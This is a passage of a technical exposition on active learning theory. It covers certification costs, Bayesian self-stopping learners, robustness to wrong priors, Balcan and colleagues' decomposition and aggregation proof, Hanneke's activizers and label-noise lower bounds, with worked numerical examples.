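An example of VC dimension 1 shows how active learning can save labels. The line is divided into cells with widths proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The class contains the all-negative classifier and, for each cell, a classifier that is positive only on that cell. To certify that "all negative" has error at most ε, the learner labels one point in each cell wider than ε. The number of labels grows like 1/√ε, from 7 for ε = 0.01 to 77 for ε = 0.0001 and 779 for ε = 0.000001. The disagreement coefficient is infinite because the cells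 narrower than r together cover a share of the line proportional to √r, which is much larger than r when r is small. But this share goes to zero as r shrinks, so the boundary has probability zero. Intervals are harder because those narrower than r cover the whole line however small r is.

Balcan and colleagues say that the condition typically fails for more complex classes. The learner then needs some other information about the target to stop early.

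### What a prior buys

One source of such information is a prior, a probability distribution over possible targets. A drug company that has tested hundreds of similar compounds might know how often no dose helped and how wide the helpful range was in the other cases. Yang, Hanneke and Carbonell (2011), in *The Sample Complexity of Self-Verifying Bayesian Active Learning*, asked whether a learner that knows the prior can stop by itself and still keep active learning's reduction in labels.

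In their setting, the target is a random draw from a prior π. The learner receives π, the data distribution D and ε, chooses how many labels to request, and returns a classifier. They call the learner correct if, for every π, D and ε, its expected error over the draws of the target and the data is at most ε. They prove that every class of finite VC dimension has a correct learner whose expected number of labels is o(1/ε) for every prior and data distribution.

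The best general bound for passive learning with a known prior is of order d/ε. For some problems, such as learning thresholds with a uniform prior and uniform data, passive learners can't improve on 1/ε. For the class of intervals, including the empty interval, no self-stopping active learner without access to the prior achieves o(1/ε) for every prior.

An older algorithm, Query by Committee, also uses a prior and stops by itself. If each query yields at least a fixed amount of information on average, the algorithm needs order log(1/ε) labels. This condition holds for linear separators with a near-uniform prior and near-uniform data on a sphere, but on other problems it can need more than order 1/ε labels.

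Intervals show how the prior helps. Yang and colleagues add a new stopping rule to the systematic search for a positive label and the two binary searches. As long as all the labels are negative, the learner computes the expected width of the target given those labels. It stops and answers "all negative" as soon as this expected width is at most ε.

Suppose the widest gap between labelled points is g. Any hidden interval is then narrower than g. Under the prior, the probability of a width above zero but below g must go to zero as g shrinks. The expected error is at most a constant times g times this small probability, so the learner can stop while g is still much larger than ε.

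Consider a prior under which, with probability 1/2, there is no interval, and otherwise the interval's width is uniform between 0 and 1 and its position is uniform. With negative labels spaced g apart, the expected remaining width is about g²/6. The table compares the number of negative labels needed to stop under this prior with the number that guarantees the same error for every target.

| Error rate ε | Labels to stop, using the prior | Labels for a certificate valid for every target |
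|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 99 |
| 0.0001 | 40 | 9,999 |
| 0.000001 | 408 | 999,999 |

The general proof uses a different stopping rule. It starts from a learner that takes a budget of n labels, ignores the prior and gives no certificate. Hanneke had shown in his 2009 doctoral thesis that there is such a learner whose expected error is at most c/n for every target, with the same c for all targets, and eventually falls faster than 1/n for any single target. The budget at which this faster decrease begins depends on the target.

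With a prior, the learner can average the error over the targets. As n grows, the targets whose error is still close to c/n make up a shrinking share of the prior. For example, if targets that make up 1% of the prior still have error c/n and the rest have error at most 0.01·c/n, the average is below 0.02·c/n. The average error therefore also falls faster than 1/n. The new learner finds the smallest number of labels for which this average is at most ε, requests that many, and stops. That number is o(1/ε).

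Before it sees any labels, this learner decides how many to request. It can estimate this number without consulting the expert by drawing targets from the prior, running the algorithm on labels it generates itself, and measuring the average error.

The size of the saving depends on the prior. Yang and colleagues prove that for intervals no single rate better than 1/ε holds for all priors. They construct a prior that gives some probability p to intervals of width 2^−i, spread equally over 2^i positions. Finding one of these intervals takes on the order of 2^i labels, and a learner that fails to find it has error at least 2^−i. At ε = p/2^(i+1), the expected number of labels is at least of order p·2^i, which is p²/2 times 1/ε. They can make the saving grow arbitrarily slowly as ε shrinks by choosing probabilities that decrease slowly enough along a sequence of ever narrower widths.

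### What "on average over the prior" permits

The guarantee is weaker than a certificate. It limits the average error over all targets the prior allows, but the error for a particular target may be much larger. In the example with ε = 0.01, the learner stops after negative labels at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. An interval still exists with a probability of about 10%, and if it does, its average width is about 0.07. The expected error is below 0.01 because the answer is exactly right about nine times out of ten, but in the remaining cases the error is on average about seven times what the user asked for.

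This may be acceptable to a company that screens thousands of compounds and cares about the overall error. Someone with a single compound might prefer a limit on the probability of a large error. By Markov's inequality, if the average error is at most εδ, the probability that the error exceeds ε is at most δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the learner would need an average error of 0.0005, which takes about 18 evenly spaced labels under this prior. That is still far fewer than 99, but the 5% now includes the chance of drawing a target for which the error may exceed ε every time the learner runs.

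### When the prior is wrong

All of these probabilities come from the prior, so they are wrong if the prior is. Suppose the learner uses the same prior and ε = 0.01, but every target is actually an interval of width 0.1 in a random position. Four evenly spaced labels miss the interval with probability 0.56. The learner then answers "all negative" and has an error of 0.1, so these misses alone contribute 0.056 to the average error. Four negative labels are unremarkable under the assumed prior, so the user cannot tell from the data that the prior is wrong.

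Using the wrong prior can raise the expected error by at most half the ℓ₁ distance between that prior and the true one, because the error rate is always between 0 and 1. The ℓ₁ distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities the two priors give to each target, and it ranges from 0 to 2. This bound is weak for a target error of 0.01, because a distance of only 0.1 allows the expected error to rise from 0.01 to 0.06.

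*Robustness of Bayesian Pool-based Active Learning Against Prior Misspecification* (Cuong, Ye and Lee, 2016) later examined how a wrong prior affects which queries a learner chooses when it has a finite pool of examples and a fixed number of labels. The paper measures the value of each set of labels with a utility function that may depend on the prior. If utility changes by at most a constant times the change in the prior (Lipschitz continuity), then the loss from using the wrong prior is at most a constant times its distance from the true prior.

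One common method picks the example whose label is hardest to guess. If utility is the share of the prior probability that the labels eliminate, this method still achieves at least 0.63 times the best possible utility with the wrong prior, minus 3.26 times the distance between that prior and the true one. Since utility can't exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing once the distance passes about 0.19. If the utility isn't Lipschitz continuous, an arbitrarily small mistake in the prior can ruin even a learner that plans its queries perfectly.

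Cuong and colleagues suggest hedging by averaging several plausible priors with equal weight. They prove that when one of these priors is the true one, a learner using the mixture performs nearly as well as the mixture allows. The mixture also did reasonably well in their experiments. But these results concern the value of the labels a learner chooses, and they do not justify a stopping rule based on the prior.

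They also consider a learner that keeps requesting labels until only one labelling of the pool is possible. If the true prior gives all its probability to one labelling, a learner that uses this prior needs no labels. A learner whose prior gives even a tiny probability to every other labelling needs labels for the whole pool. The wrong prior increases the number of labels requested, but the final answer is still correct because the learner decides when to stop from the version space, not the prior.

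CAL's certificate is valid however the learner chooses its queries, so a user with a doubtful prior can likewise use the prior to guide the queries and the diameter of V to decide when to stop. A bad prior then wastes labels but does not make the certificate false. If the target is all negative, however, this learner again needs order 1/ε labels, because the saving in the table came from using the prior to decide when to stop.

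## Learning without a certificate: a procedure that beats random labelling

Some targets, such as the all-negative classifier among intervals, take order 1/ε labels to certify, whichever queries the learner chooses. Balcan and colleagues prove that finding an accurate classifier takes fewer labels than that once ε is small enough. This holds for every concept class of finite VC dimension and every data distribution, and the proof gives a procedure that a learner could follow in principle.

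### The theorem

Take any passive learner, and let Sp(ε, δ, h) be the number of random labels after which its error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ when the target is h. Balcan and colleagues show that some active learner has a true label complexity Sa with

Sa(ε, δ, h) = o(Sp(ε/4, δ, h))

for every target h on which Sp grows without bound as ε goes to 0. The active learner's label count becomes a vanishing fraction of the passive learner's. The same active learner does this for all such targets, but the value of ε at which it pulls ahead depends on the target.

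The theorem excludes targets that the passive learner gets exactly right after finitely many labels, with probability at least 1 − δ. For these, the passive count stops growing as ε shrinks, so no other count can grow more slowly. The constant 4 comes from the proof, and a more careful argument brings it as close to 1 as desired. It matters little when the passive learner needs order 1/ε labels, since dividing ε by 4 only multiplies the count by 4.

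Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth give a passive algorithm that needs at most (kd/ε) log(1/δ) labels for every target, with a constant k below 200. As a corollary, applying the theorem to this algorithm gives an active learner that needs o(1/ε) labels for every target in the class. The theorem covers every target because the bound grows without limit as ε shrinks, whatever the target is.

The theorem is more general than the corollary because it applies to any passive learner. If a passive learner needs only on the order of 1/√ε labels for some target, the active learner built from it needs o(1/√ε) labels for the same target.

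### Labels the learner gets for free

The proof begins with classes in which the boundary of every classifier has probability zero. This is the condition under which a certificate takes o(1/ε) labels, and the learner again spends the first third of its t labels on random examples. With probability at least 1 − δ/8, any two classifiers in the version space V then disagree on at most

c · (d ln t + ln(1/δ)) / t

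of the examples, where c is a universal constant. As t grows, this bound and the probability p of the region of disagreement both go to zero.

As before, the learner then goes through a batch of fresh random examples, fills in every label on which V agrees and requests the rest. With another t/3 labels, it therefore gets about t/(3p) correctly labelled examples, a number that grows faster than t.

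For a threshold with examples spread evenly over the line, 100 random labels leave a bracket about 0.02 wide. The next 100 labels then cover about 5,000 examples. With 1,000 labels in each phase instead, the bracket is about 0.002 wide and the learner obtains about 500,000 labelled examples. In general, a budget of t yields about t²/18. (These are direct calculations, as are the other worked numbers in this section.)

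The learner gives the whole enlarged set to the passive learner. It fixes the size of the batch before drawing it and includes every example, so the set is an ordinary random sample with correct labels, and the passive learner's guarantee applies. The guarantee would not apply if the learner passed on only the examples whose labels it had requested, because those all come from the region of disagreement and don't represent the full data distribution.

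The formal proof uses a smaller batch of t/(36 p ln(8/δ)) examples to keep the probability of requesting labels for more than t/3 of them below δ/8. At δ = 0.05 the batch is about t/(183p), so a threshold learner with a budget of 3,000 label requests gets about 8,200 labelled examples instead of 500,000. The batch size still grows faster than t, which is enough for the theorem.

The saving arises because t grows more slowly than Sp. To reach error ε, the passive learner needs Sp(ε, δ, h) examples, and the enlarged set contains that many once t is at least a constant times p·Sp. As ε shrinks, Sp grows without bound, so t must grow too, which drives p to zero. The ratio of t to Sp therefore also goes to zero.

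The passive learner may fail with probability δ, so the active learner splits the enlarged set into four parts. It trains the passive learner separately on three of them. The chance that all three runs fail is at most δ³, which is below δ/16 because the definitions assume that δ is under 1/4. On the fourth part, it picks any classifier in V that fits the labels, in case the passive learner does worse than the ordinary guarantee for random samples. It uses the last third of the budget to choose among the four results. This selection method, which the proof uses again later, can double the error.

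### Splitting the class until the region shrinks

Inferring labels outside the region of disagreement doesn't help if that region stays large. When the target is the all-negative interval, every example remains in the region after any number of negative labels, so p stays at 1 and t/3 label requests produce only t/3 labelled examples.

But a classifier's boundary depends on which other classifiers are in the class. If the all-negative classifier is alone in one subclass, no other classifier there can disagree with it. In the other subclass, which contains the intervals of positive width, the region of disagreement shrinks to the target's two endpoints. The free-label method therefore works in both subclasses.

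Balcan and colleagues show that a similar split exists for every class of finite VC dimension d. Their procedure takes a class H and sets aside the classifiers whose boundary within H has probability zero. It sorts the rest into narrow bands by the probability of their boundaries. The top of each band is 1 + 2^−(d+3) times its bottom, or 33/32 times when d = 2. The procedure then repeats these steps on each band, treating it as a new class. A classifier's boundary may be smaller within its band, because the band may exclude classifiers that disagreed with it.

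For single intervals, one round is enough. The procedure separates out the intervals of positive width and puts the all-negative classifier in its own band, where its boundary vanishes.

The procedure splits the class of unions of up to two intervals in two rounds. The first round separates out the targets that need two intervals. A single interval still has the whole line as its boundary, since a tiny second interval or a tiny gap could be anywhere, so this round leaves it grouped with the all-negative classifier. The second round separates single intervals from the all-negative classifier, exactly as in the single-interval problem. The result is three subclasses, containing the targets with no interval, one interval and two intervals.

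A proof by contradiction shows that the process never goes more than d rounds deep. Suppose d = 1 and the procedure has made two rounds of bands, so there is a band inside a band inside the full class C.

1. Take a classifier h from the inner band. Its boundary within the outer band has positive probability. There is therefore another classifier g in the outer band, as close to h as we like, that gives some point x₁ the opposite label.
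2. Both h and g belong to the outer band, so their boundaries within C have almost the same probability. Because h and g are close together, these boundaries also lie in almost the same part of the data. They must therefore overlap, and we can choose a point x₂ in the overlap.
3. Since x₂ is in the boundary of h, C contains a classifier arbitrarily close to h that gives x₂ the opposite label. The same is true of g. If the changes are small enough, they leave the labels of x₁ alone.
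4. These four classifiers label x₁ and x₂ in all four possible ways, so C has a VC dimension of at least 2, which contradicts d = 1.

(The full proof works with small sets of positive probability before choosing the points, so that a small enough change cannot affect a whole set.)

In general, each additional round adds one point that the class can label both ways independently of the others. A recursion of depth d + 1 would give d + 1 such points, one more than the VC dimension allows. For this argument to work, up to 2^(d+1) boundaries must share some points. The narrow bands make this possible because each boundary misses so little of the region containing the boundaries that together they miss at most about half of it.

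Each final subclass therefore has an address consisting of at most d band numbers, plus a note of where the procedure set it aside. There are countably many addresses, so the learner can list the subclasses as C₁, C₂, C₃, and so on.

This general procedure is hard to carry out for a real class, and Balcan and colleagues suggest a simpler one that often works. It collects the classifiers whose disagreement coefficient is infinite, recomputes the coefficients within that collection, and repeats until none is infinite. Splitting the class only once, by difficulty of certification, is not enough. Among unions of two intervals, for example, the targets that are hard to certify include both the single intervals and the all-negative classifier. If these stay in one group, the all-negative classifier is as hard to certify as before.

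### Choosing among the answers

The learner now has a list of subclasses and a good learning algorithm Aᵢ for each one, but it doesn't know which subclass contains the target. Balcan and colleagues' aggregation procedure runs several of the algorithms and compares their results. Given a budget t and confidence parameter δ, it works as follows:

1. Let k be the largest whole number for which k²⌈72 ln(4k/δ)⌉ is at most t/2. The brackets mean rounding up.
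2. For each i from 1 to k, run Aᵢ with a budget of t/(4i²), rounded down, and confidence parameter δ/2. Call the resulting classifier hᵢ.
3. For each pair hᵢ and hⱼ that differ with positive probability, go through fresh unlabelled examples until N = ⌈72 ln(4k/δ)⌉ of them receive different labels from the two classifiers. Request the labels of those N examples and count the mistakes each classifier makes.
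4. For each classifier, find its highest number of mistakes in any comparison. Return the classifier for which this number is lowest.

The budgets in the second step add up to less than t/2, because the sum of 1/i² over all i is only about 1.64. Each subclass also gets a fixed share of the total. If the target is in C₃, for example, A₃ receives about t/36 labels, however many other subclasses the procedure tries. With equal shares, A₃'s fraction of the budget would shrink as k grew, which could cancel the saving.

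Let Sᵢ be the label complexity of Aᵢ on its own subclass. If the target h is in Cᵢ, the procedure reaches error ε with probability at least 1 − δ once t is at least

max{ 4i²⌈Sᵢ(ε/2, δ/2, h)⌉, 2i²⌈72 ln(4i/δ)⌉ }

If more than one subclass contains h, the smallest of these bounds applies.

The second term ensures that k is at least i, so the procedure runs Aᵢ. The first term ensures that Aᵢ has enough labels to reach error at most ε/2 with probability at least 1 − δ/2. When it does, at least one of the k classifiers has error at most ε/2. It remains to show that the comparisons pick a classifier whose error is at most twice that of the best one.

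Call the best classifier b. When b and another classifier disagree on an example, exactly one of them is wrong, because there are only two possible labels. Since b has the lower error, it is wrong on at most half of these examples. We therefore expect it to make at most N/2 mistakes in a comparison of N examples. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a random average is likely to stray from its expected value, bounds the probability of more than 7N/12 mistakes by exp(−N/72), and the choice of N makes this at most δ/(4k). So with probability at least 1 − δ/4, b makes at most 7N/12 mistakes in every comparison it takes part in.

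The returned classifier has the lowest worst count, so it also makes at most 7N/12 mistakes against b. A classifier that is wrong on more than two-thirds of its disagreements with b has an expected count above 8N/12. By the same inequality, the chance that any such classifier makes 7N/12 or fewer mistakes is at most δ/4. With probability at least 1 − δ/4, then, the returned classifier is wrong on at most two-thirds of the examples where it differs from b, and b is wrong on at least a third of them. Everywhere else they make the same mistakes. The returned classifier's error is therefore at most twice b's, and so at most ε. The three failure probabilities, δ/2, δ/4 and δ/4, add up to δ.

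Within the target's subclass, the free-label learner needs o(Sp(ε/2, δ, h)) labels. The aggregation procedure runs this learner at ε/2, which changes the ε/2 in that bound to ε/4, and multiplies its label count by 4i². Since i is fixed for any one target, this factor does not change the rate. The second term in the procedure's bound does not depend on ε, so the theorem follows.

The factor can still be large in practice. For single intervals, let C₁ contain the all-negative classifier, let C₂ contain the intervals of positive width, and let A₂ be the two-phase learner. For i = 2 and δ = 0.05, the second term of the bound is 8 × 366 = 2,928 labels. The table compares the aggregation bound with the number of labels needed by the two-phase learner alone, which is already correct by default when there is no interval.

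| Width w | Error rate ε | Two-phase learner alone | Aggregation procedure | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 30 | 2,928 | 473 |
| 0.2 | 0.0001 | 44 | 2,928 | about 47,400 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 3,025 | 59,520 | about 47,400 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 3,037 | 59,712 | about 4,740,000 |

The aggregation figures are upper bounds, so fewer labels might be enough. But in two of the four rows, the guarantee requires more labels than random labelling does. The general procedure is useful mainly as a proof that savings exist, and a learner designed for a particular class can need far fewer labels.

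### Why the winner comes without an error bound

The comparisons rank classifiers without measuring how good any of them is. Suppose h₁ is all negative and h₂ is positive on a stretch of probability 0.001. At δ = 0.05, comparing two classifiers takes 366 labels. The learner goes through about 366,000 unlabelled examples to find 366 on which h₁ and h₂ differ, and the labels of those 366 show clearly which classifier is better. If the learner labelled 366 random examples, there would be a 69% chance that none fell in the stretch, in which case the two classifiers would look equally good.

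The number of labels per comparison depends on k and δ, but not on ε. The procedure can therefore choose between two very accurate classifiers with few labels, but for the same reason the results give little information about the error. A classifier with an error of 0.000001 might beat one with an error of 0.001 by the same count as a classifier with an error of 0.1 beats one with an error of 0.3.

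When the learner compares candidates, it never requests labels at points where they all agree, so it cannot discover a mistake they all share. Suppose the class allows two intervals and the target has one from 0.4 to 0.6 and another from 0.8 to 0.81. If the algorithm for two-interval targets has not yet found the narrow interval, every candidate may label that stretch negative. The proof guarantees an error at most twice that of the best candidate, but the learner would have to know the best candidate's error to turn this into a certificate.

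The proof shows that the best candidate has error at most ε/2 once the budget is large enough, but the required budget depends on the unknown target through i and Sᵢ(ε/2, δ/2, h).

Each algorithm could provide an error bound, since a certificate takes only o(1/ε) labels within a subclass whose boundaries have probability zero. But this bound and the labels the algorithm infers without querying the expert are guaranteed correct only if the target belongs to the subclass. For example, an algorithm that assumes there is exactly one interval will label points far from it negative, and some of these labels will be wrong if there is a second interval. The aggregation procedure tolerates such mistakes because it compares the candidates only on labels that the expert has provided. If it selects the classifier from C₂, this doesn't prove that the target is in C₂, so the conditional certificate still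 doesn't guarantee the error bound.

Dasgupta asked whether an active learner might benefit from "placing bets" on certain hypotheses after looking at the unlabelled data. Balcan and colleagues suggest that their decompositions can be read as an answer. The order of the subclasses represents a preference, and each algorithm runs as if its own bet were correct. Unlike a prior, the order includes no probabilities, so the learner cannot calculate how likely a bet is to be right.

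### A class the learner can list one by one

The loss of the certificate is easiest to see when the whole class can be written as a list h₁, h₂, h₃, and so on, possibly without end. Each hypothesis can be its own subclass. The algorithm for that subclass simply returns the hypothesis and needs no labels, so only the cost of the comparisons remains. If the target is hᵢ, the bound becomes

2i²⌈72 ln(4i/δ)⌉

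This does not depend on ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner reaches every error level, however small, after the same finite number of labels. At δ = 0.05, the arithmetic gives:

| Place of the target in the list | Labels that suffice for every ε |
|---|---|
| 1 | 632 |
| 2 | 2,928 |
| 10 | 96,400 |
| 100 | 12,960,000 |

For the tenth hypothesis, each comparison takes ⌈72 ln 800⌉ = 482 labels, so the total is 2 × 10² × 482 = 96,400 labels. Few people could collect that many, even though the total is O(1), the best possible asymptotic rate.

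Most of those labels are needed only because a general procedure is being used on an easy problem. The aggregation procedure must work even when every candidate is slightly wrong, so it cannot rule out a candidate for one mistake. Here, one hypothesis is exactly right and the labels contain no errors, so a single mistake is enough. The learner can start with h₁ as its current guess, find an example on which h₁ and h₂ differ, request its label and discard the hypothesis that got it wrong. It then compares the remaining hypothesis with h₃, and continues down the list. The target is never discarded, so if it is the tenth hypothesis, it becomes the learner's guess after at most 9 labels and stays so.

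A passive learner that returns the first hypothesis on the list consistent with its random labels also finds the target eventually. But if an earlier hypothesis differs from the target on only one example in a million, the passive learner needs about 3 million random labels to rule it out with 95% probability. The active learner needs one label, plus enough unlabelled examples to find a point where the two hypotheses differ.

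After those 9 labels, the active learner still cannot verify that it has finished. Its current hypothesis has passed every test so far, but so would a hypothesis that is about to fail the next one. If the list is infinite, there are always more hypotheses to test. For example, the intervals with rational end-points form a countable class. If the target is the all-negative classifier, the learner finds it after a fixed number of labels that depends only on the classifier's place in the list. But certifying that the error is at most 0.0001 still takes at least 4,500 labels, because the equal-cells argument needs only intervals with rational end-points and so applies to this class too.

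### What the learner must know about the data

The procedure assumes that the learner knows the data distribution D. It uses D to calculate the probability of the region of disagreement, which determines how many examples it can label without a query, and to check whether two candidates differ with positive probability. A large pool of unlabelled examples could give a good estimate of the region's probability.

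The decomposition depends on D more heavily, because it separates boundaries of probability zero from boundaries of any positive probability. Suppose no examples fall between 0.3 and 0.4. An interval inside that gap is then equivalent to the all-negative classifier and belongs in the same subclass. If one example in a billion falls in the gap, the interval may belong in a different subclass, but a finite pool will usually look the same in both cases. Hanneke notes that replacing some of the calculations with estimates from the data does not remove the dependence on D.

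He also lists running time among the questions the theorem left open. The theory measures only the number of labels, not the time the learner spends computing boundaries, dividing the class into subclasses and searching for examples on which two nearly identical classifiers disagree.

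## When the data distribution is unknown or the labels are noisy

The general procedure of Balcan and colleagues works only if the learner knows the data distribution D and every label is correct. Few real problems meet either condition. Hanneke removed the need to know D within a few years. Handling noisy labels took longer. The main result for them guarantees a smaller reduction in the number of labels needed, but unlike with the earlier results, the user can calculate the reduction before requesting any labels.

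### Wrapping a passive learner

Many practical active learners choose examples by a rule of thumb and pass the labeled examples to a standard passive algorithm, such as logistic regression or a support vector machine. In *Activized Learning*, Hanneke asks whether a general wrapper can choose examples for any passive algorithm and always reduce the number of labels it needs. If so, decades of work on passive learning would carry over to active learning.

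He measures average error, so let Λp(ε) be the number of random labels that bring the passive learner's expected error down to ε for a given target and distribution. Let Λa(ε) be the number of label requests that do the same for the active learner built from it. The wrapper is an activizer for the passive learner if, for every nontrivial target and distribution, some constant c gives

Λa(cε) = o(Λp(ε))

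This is the same kind of saving as in Balcan and colleagues' 2008 theorem. The constant c, like the 4 in that theorem, allows the active learner's error to be a few times larger.

The word "nontrivial" excludes two kinds of case. In the first, the passive learner never reaches error ε, so there is no finite label count to improve on. In the second, it already needs at most a power of log(1/ε) labels, perhaps because its default guess is the target. Hanneke's condition excludes slightly more than the 2008 theorem, which excluded only targets for which the passive label count stops growing.

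Hanneke proves that a single wrapper is an activizer for every passive learner, for any class of finite VC dimension. He calls such a wrapper universal. It is the same for every data distribution D and learns what it needs about D from unlabelled examples, whereas the 2008 theorem allowed a different active learner for each distribution. Hanneke compares such results to proofs of universal consistency, which show that an algorithm eventually succeeds on every problem but not how soon it succeeds on a particular one.

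A wrapper that infers labels only where the whole version space agrees, as CAL does, is not universal, because it can infer almost no labels when the target is the all-negative interval. Hanneke's solution is to infer labels before the whole version space agrees on them.

### Inferring labels from sets of points

A set of classifiers shatters some points if it can label them in every possible way. The VC dimension d applies this idea to the whole class, and Hanneke applies it to the version space V. Given a budget of n labels, his method works as follows:

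1. Label n/3 random examples. Let V be the set of classifiers in the class that agree with all of these labels.
2. For each k from 1 to d + 1, build a separate training sample. To do this, draw many sets S of k − 1 unlabelled examples and keep those that V shatters.
3. For each new example x, find the fraction of the kept sets that V still shatters when x joins them. If the fraction is at least one half, request the label of x. Otherwise, infer it.
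4. To infer the label, try both possibilities. Remove from V the classifiers that label x negative, and count how many of the kept sets the remaining classifiers fail to shatter. Then do the same with the classifiers that label x positive. Reject the label that causes more failures and give x the other one.
5. Train the passive learner on each of the d + 1 samples. Use the last n/3 labels to compare the resulting classifiers on examples where they differ, and return the winner.

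The requests in step 3 share the middle third of the budget. If few examples need a request for some value of k, the sample for that k can be very large.

When k = 1, the set S is empty, so step 3 only checks whether V allows both labels for x. CAL uses this rule, and the inferred labels are certain. For larger k, the method infers labels that V does not determine.

### The all-negative interval again

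Suppose the examples are spread evenly over [0, 1], the class consists of intervals, and the target is all negative. With a budget of 300, the learner labels 100 random examples and gets 100 negatives. These divide the line into 101 gaps, the widest of which is about 0.05 on average. V now contains the all-negative classifier and every interval that fits inside one gap. (The numbers here and in the later examples are direct calculations.)

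For k = 1, almost every example could still be positive, so the learner has to request its label. For k = 2, each set S is a single point s. V shatters {s, x} only if some interval in V contains both points, which requires them to lie in the same gap between known negatives. The widest gap holds only about 5% of the examples, so V shatters {s, x} for at most about 5% of the points s. The learner infers the label because this is far below one half.

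If x is positive, the only intervals left in V are those that contain x, and they all lie in the same gap as x. None of them can make a point s in another gap positive, so V fails to shatter at least about 95% of the sets. If x is negative, V still contains the all-negative classifier and narrow intervals around almost every other s, so it shatters nearly all the sets. The learner therefore infers that x is negative.

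It can do this for every example in the pool without another request. If the pool contains 100,000 more examples, the passive learner receives 100,000 correct labels. A passive learner that returns the widest interval its labels allow has an average error of about 0.021 with 300 random labels and about 0.00012 with the inferred labels. The inferred labels don't help a passive learner that returns "all negative" by default, because that answer is already right.

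### Why the inference is usually right

The value of k that works for a given target is the smallest k for which classifiers arbitrarily close to that target have zero probability of shattering k random examples. For an interval of positive width, k is 1, because nearby intervals disagree with it only near its two ends. For the all-negative target, k is 2, because a tiny interval can cover any one point but not two separate ones.

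If the class allows up to two intervals, k is 1 for targets that need two intervals, 2 for targets with one interval and 3 for the all-negative target. The earlier procedure split the class into the same three groups, but Hanneke's learner reaches them without calculating any boundaries. The right k is not given in advance, so the learner tries every value up to d + 1 and uses the comparisons to choose among them. Larger values are unnecessary because the class cannot shatter d + 1 points.

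For the right k, the argument has three steps:

- Take a set S of k − 1 examples that classifiers very close to the target can shatter. Since these classifiers differ from the target on almost no examples, they nearly all give a new example x its true label. They also agree with the labels the learner has seen, so they are in V.
- If the learner assumes the true label for x, these classifiers therefore remain in V, and V still shatters S.
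- After enough random labels, V contains only classifiers close to the target, so it almost never shatters S together with x. One of the two labels for x must then prevent V from shattering S. Since the true label does not, the wrong one does.

The learner takes a majority vote over many sets S because the argument can fail for a few of them. As the budget grows, the fraction of examples with wrong inferred labels goes to zero.

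None of this proves that a particular inferred label is right. Suppose the target is an interval of width 0.001. There is a 90% chance that all 100 random labels miss it. The learner then sees 100 negatives and no positives, as before, so it infers a negative label for every example, including those inside the interval, and it cannot detect these errors from the data. With a larger budget, a random label will eventually fall inside the interval. V then includes only intervals that contain that positive point, and the certain inferences from k = 1 are enough.

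Unlike CAL, Hanneke's method relies on the labelling becoming clear for each fixed target once the label budget is large enough. For the all-negative target, it cannot certify its accuracy with so few labels, because a certificate takes order 1/ε labels however the learner chooses them.

The method also requires a lot of computation. To check whether V shatters k points, the learner must find a classifier in V for each of the 2^k labellings, and it repeats this for many sets of points and every example in the pool. This is easy for thresholds and intervals, but even one such check can be hard for richer classes.

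### When some labels are wrong

Everything so far assumes that some classifier in the class is perfect. In practice, experts make mistakes, two patients with the same measurements may have different diagnoses, and the true rule may be more complicated than any classifier in the class. Theorists call the setting without this assumption agnostic. Let β be the lowest error rate of any classifier in the class. The learner now aims for an error rate of at most β + ε, so ε limits the excess over β rather than the total error.

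CAL fails here because a single wrong label can remove the best classifier from the version space. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford's A² (Agnostic Active) was the first general algorithm for the agnostic setting. Like CAL, A² requests labels only where the remaining classifiers disagree. But it discards a classifier only when another performs better on the labeled data by more than sampling error could explain. Wiener and colleagues describe A² as the first general-purpose agnostic method with a proven advantage over passive learning.

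Noise limits how large this advantage can be. Suppose a tenth of the examples form a group whose labels are random, with a 55% chance of going one way and a 45% chance of going the other. All other labels are certain. The class contains two classifiers that differ only on this group, one labelling it positive and the other negative. The better classifier has an error of 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045 and the worse one has an error of 0.055, so a learner must find out which label is more likely in the group to get an excess error below 0.01.

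If one example in ten falls in a group where either 55% or 45% of the labels are positive, it takes about 270 labels from the group to tell which with 95% confidence. An active learner can request only those labels, but a passive learner needs about 2,700 because it draws its examples at random.

| Lean of the labels | Excess error of the wrong choice | Active labels | Passive labels |
|---|---|---|---|
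| 55% | 0.01 | about 270 | about 2,700 |
| 50.5% | 0.001 | about 27,000 | about 270,000 |
| 50.05% | 0.0001 | about 2.7 million | about 27 million |

Both learners need a hundred times as many labels for each tenfold reduction in ε, and the active learner always needs a tenth as many as the passive learner.

For general β and ε, give the group a probability of 2β and let the labels lean by ε/(4β) from one half. The best classifier's error is then close to β, and the wrong choice costs ε. Detecting a lean of size b takes on the order of 1/b² labels, which here is 16β²/ε². Only a fraction 2β of random examples fall in the group, so a passive learner needs 8β/ε². With d such groups in place of one, both counts grow in proportion to d. Any active learner therefore needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of

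d · β²/ε²

labels. Hanneke traces this limit to Kääriäinen, who showed in 2006 that if a bound describes the noise only through β, it can improve on passive learning by at most a constant factor. The factor here is about 1/β, which does not grow as ε shrinks.

*Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) describes the same limit in another way. The number of labels its algorithm requests over n examples includes a term proportional to β·n, which is unavoidable in the worst case. A passive learner needs n to be of order dβ/ε², and for that n the term is again of order dβ²/ε².

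Fixed labels can have the same effect as coin flips. Suppose the expert always gives the same answer for the same example, but the true rule is too complicated for the class. If 55% of the examples in the group are positive, in no pattern that the class can express, the learner still has to estimate this percentage from a sample. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies passive learning with fixed labels of this kind. The number of labels needed depends on the diameter K of the class, which here means the largest number of points on which two of its classifiers differ. If K is infinite, as for thresholds and intervals on a line, the worst case still takes order 1/ε² labels. If K is finite, the learner can memorize the labels it sees, and the number falls to order 1/ε times a factor that grows with the cube root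 of K.

### Noise that is easier to handle

The lower bound uses labels whose probabilities approach 50/50 as ε shrinks. If the expert is right 80% of the time on every example, binary search still works. At each step, the learner requests the labels of 15 neighbouring examples and takes the majority, which is wrong with probability about 0.004. Ten steps take 150 labels and, with at least 95% probability, find the threshold to within 0.001. For the same overall noise rate, β = 0.2, and ε = 0.001, the worst-case expression β²/ε² is 40,000.

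This is an example of Massart noise, in which the probability of a wrong label stays below one half by at least some fixed margin γ. Tsybakov noise is a weaker condition that allows some labels to be arbitrarily close to coin flips, as long as there are not many of them. If η(x) is the probability that x is positive, the condition is

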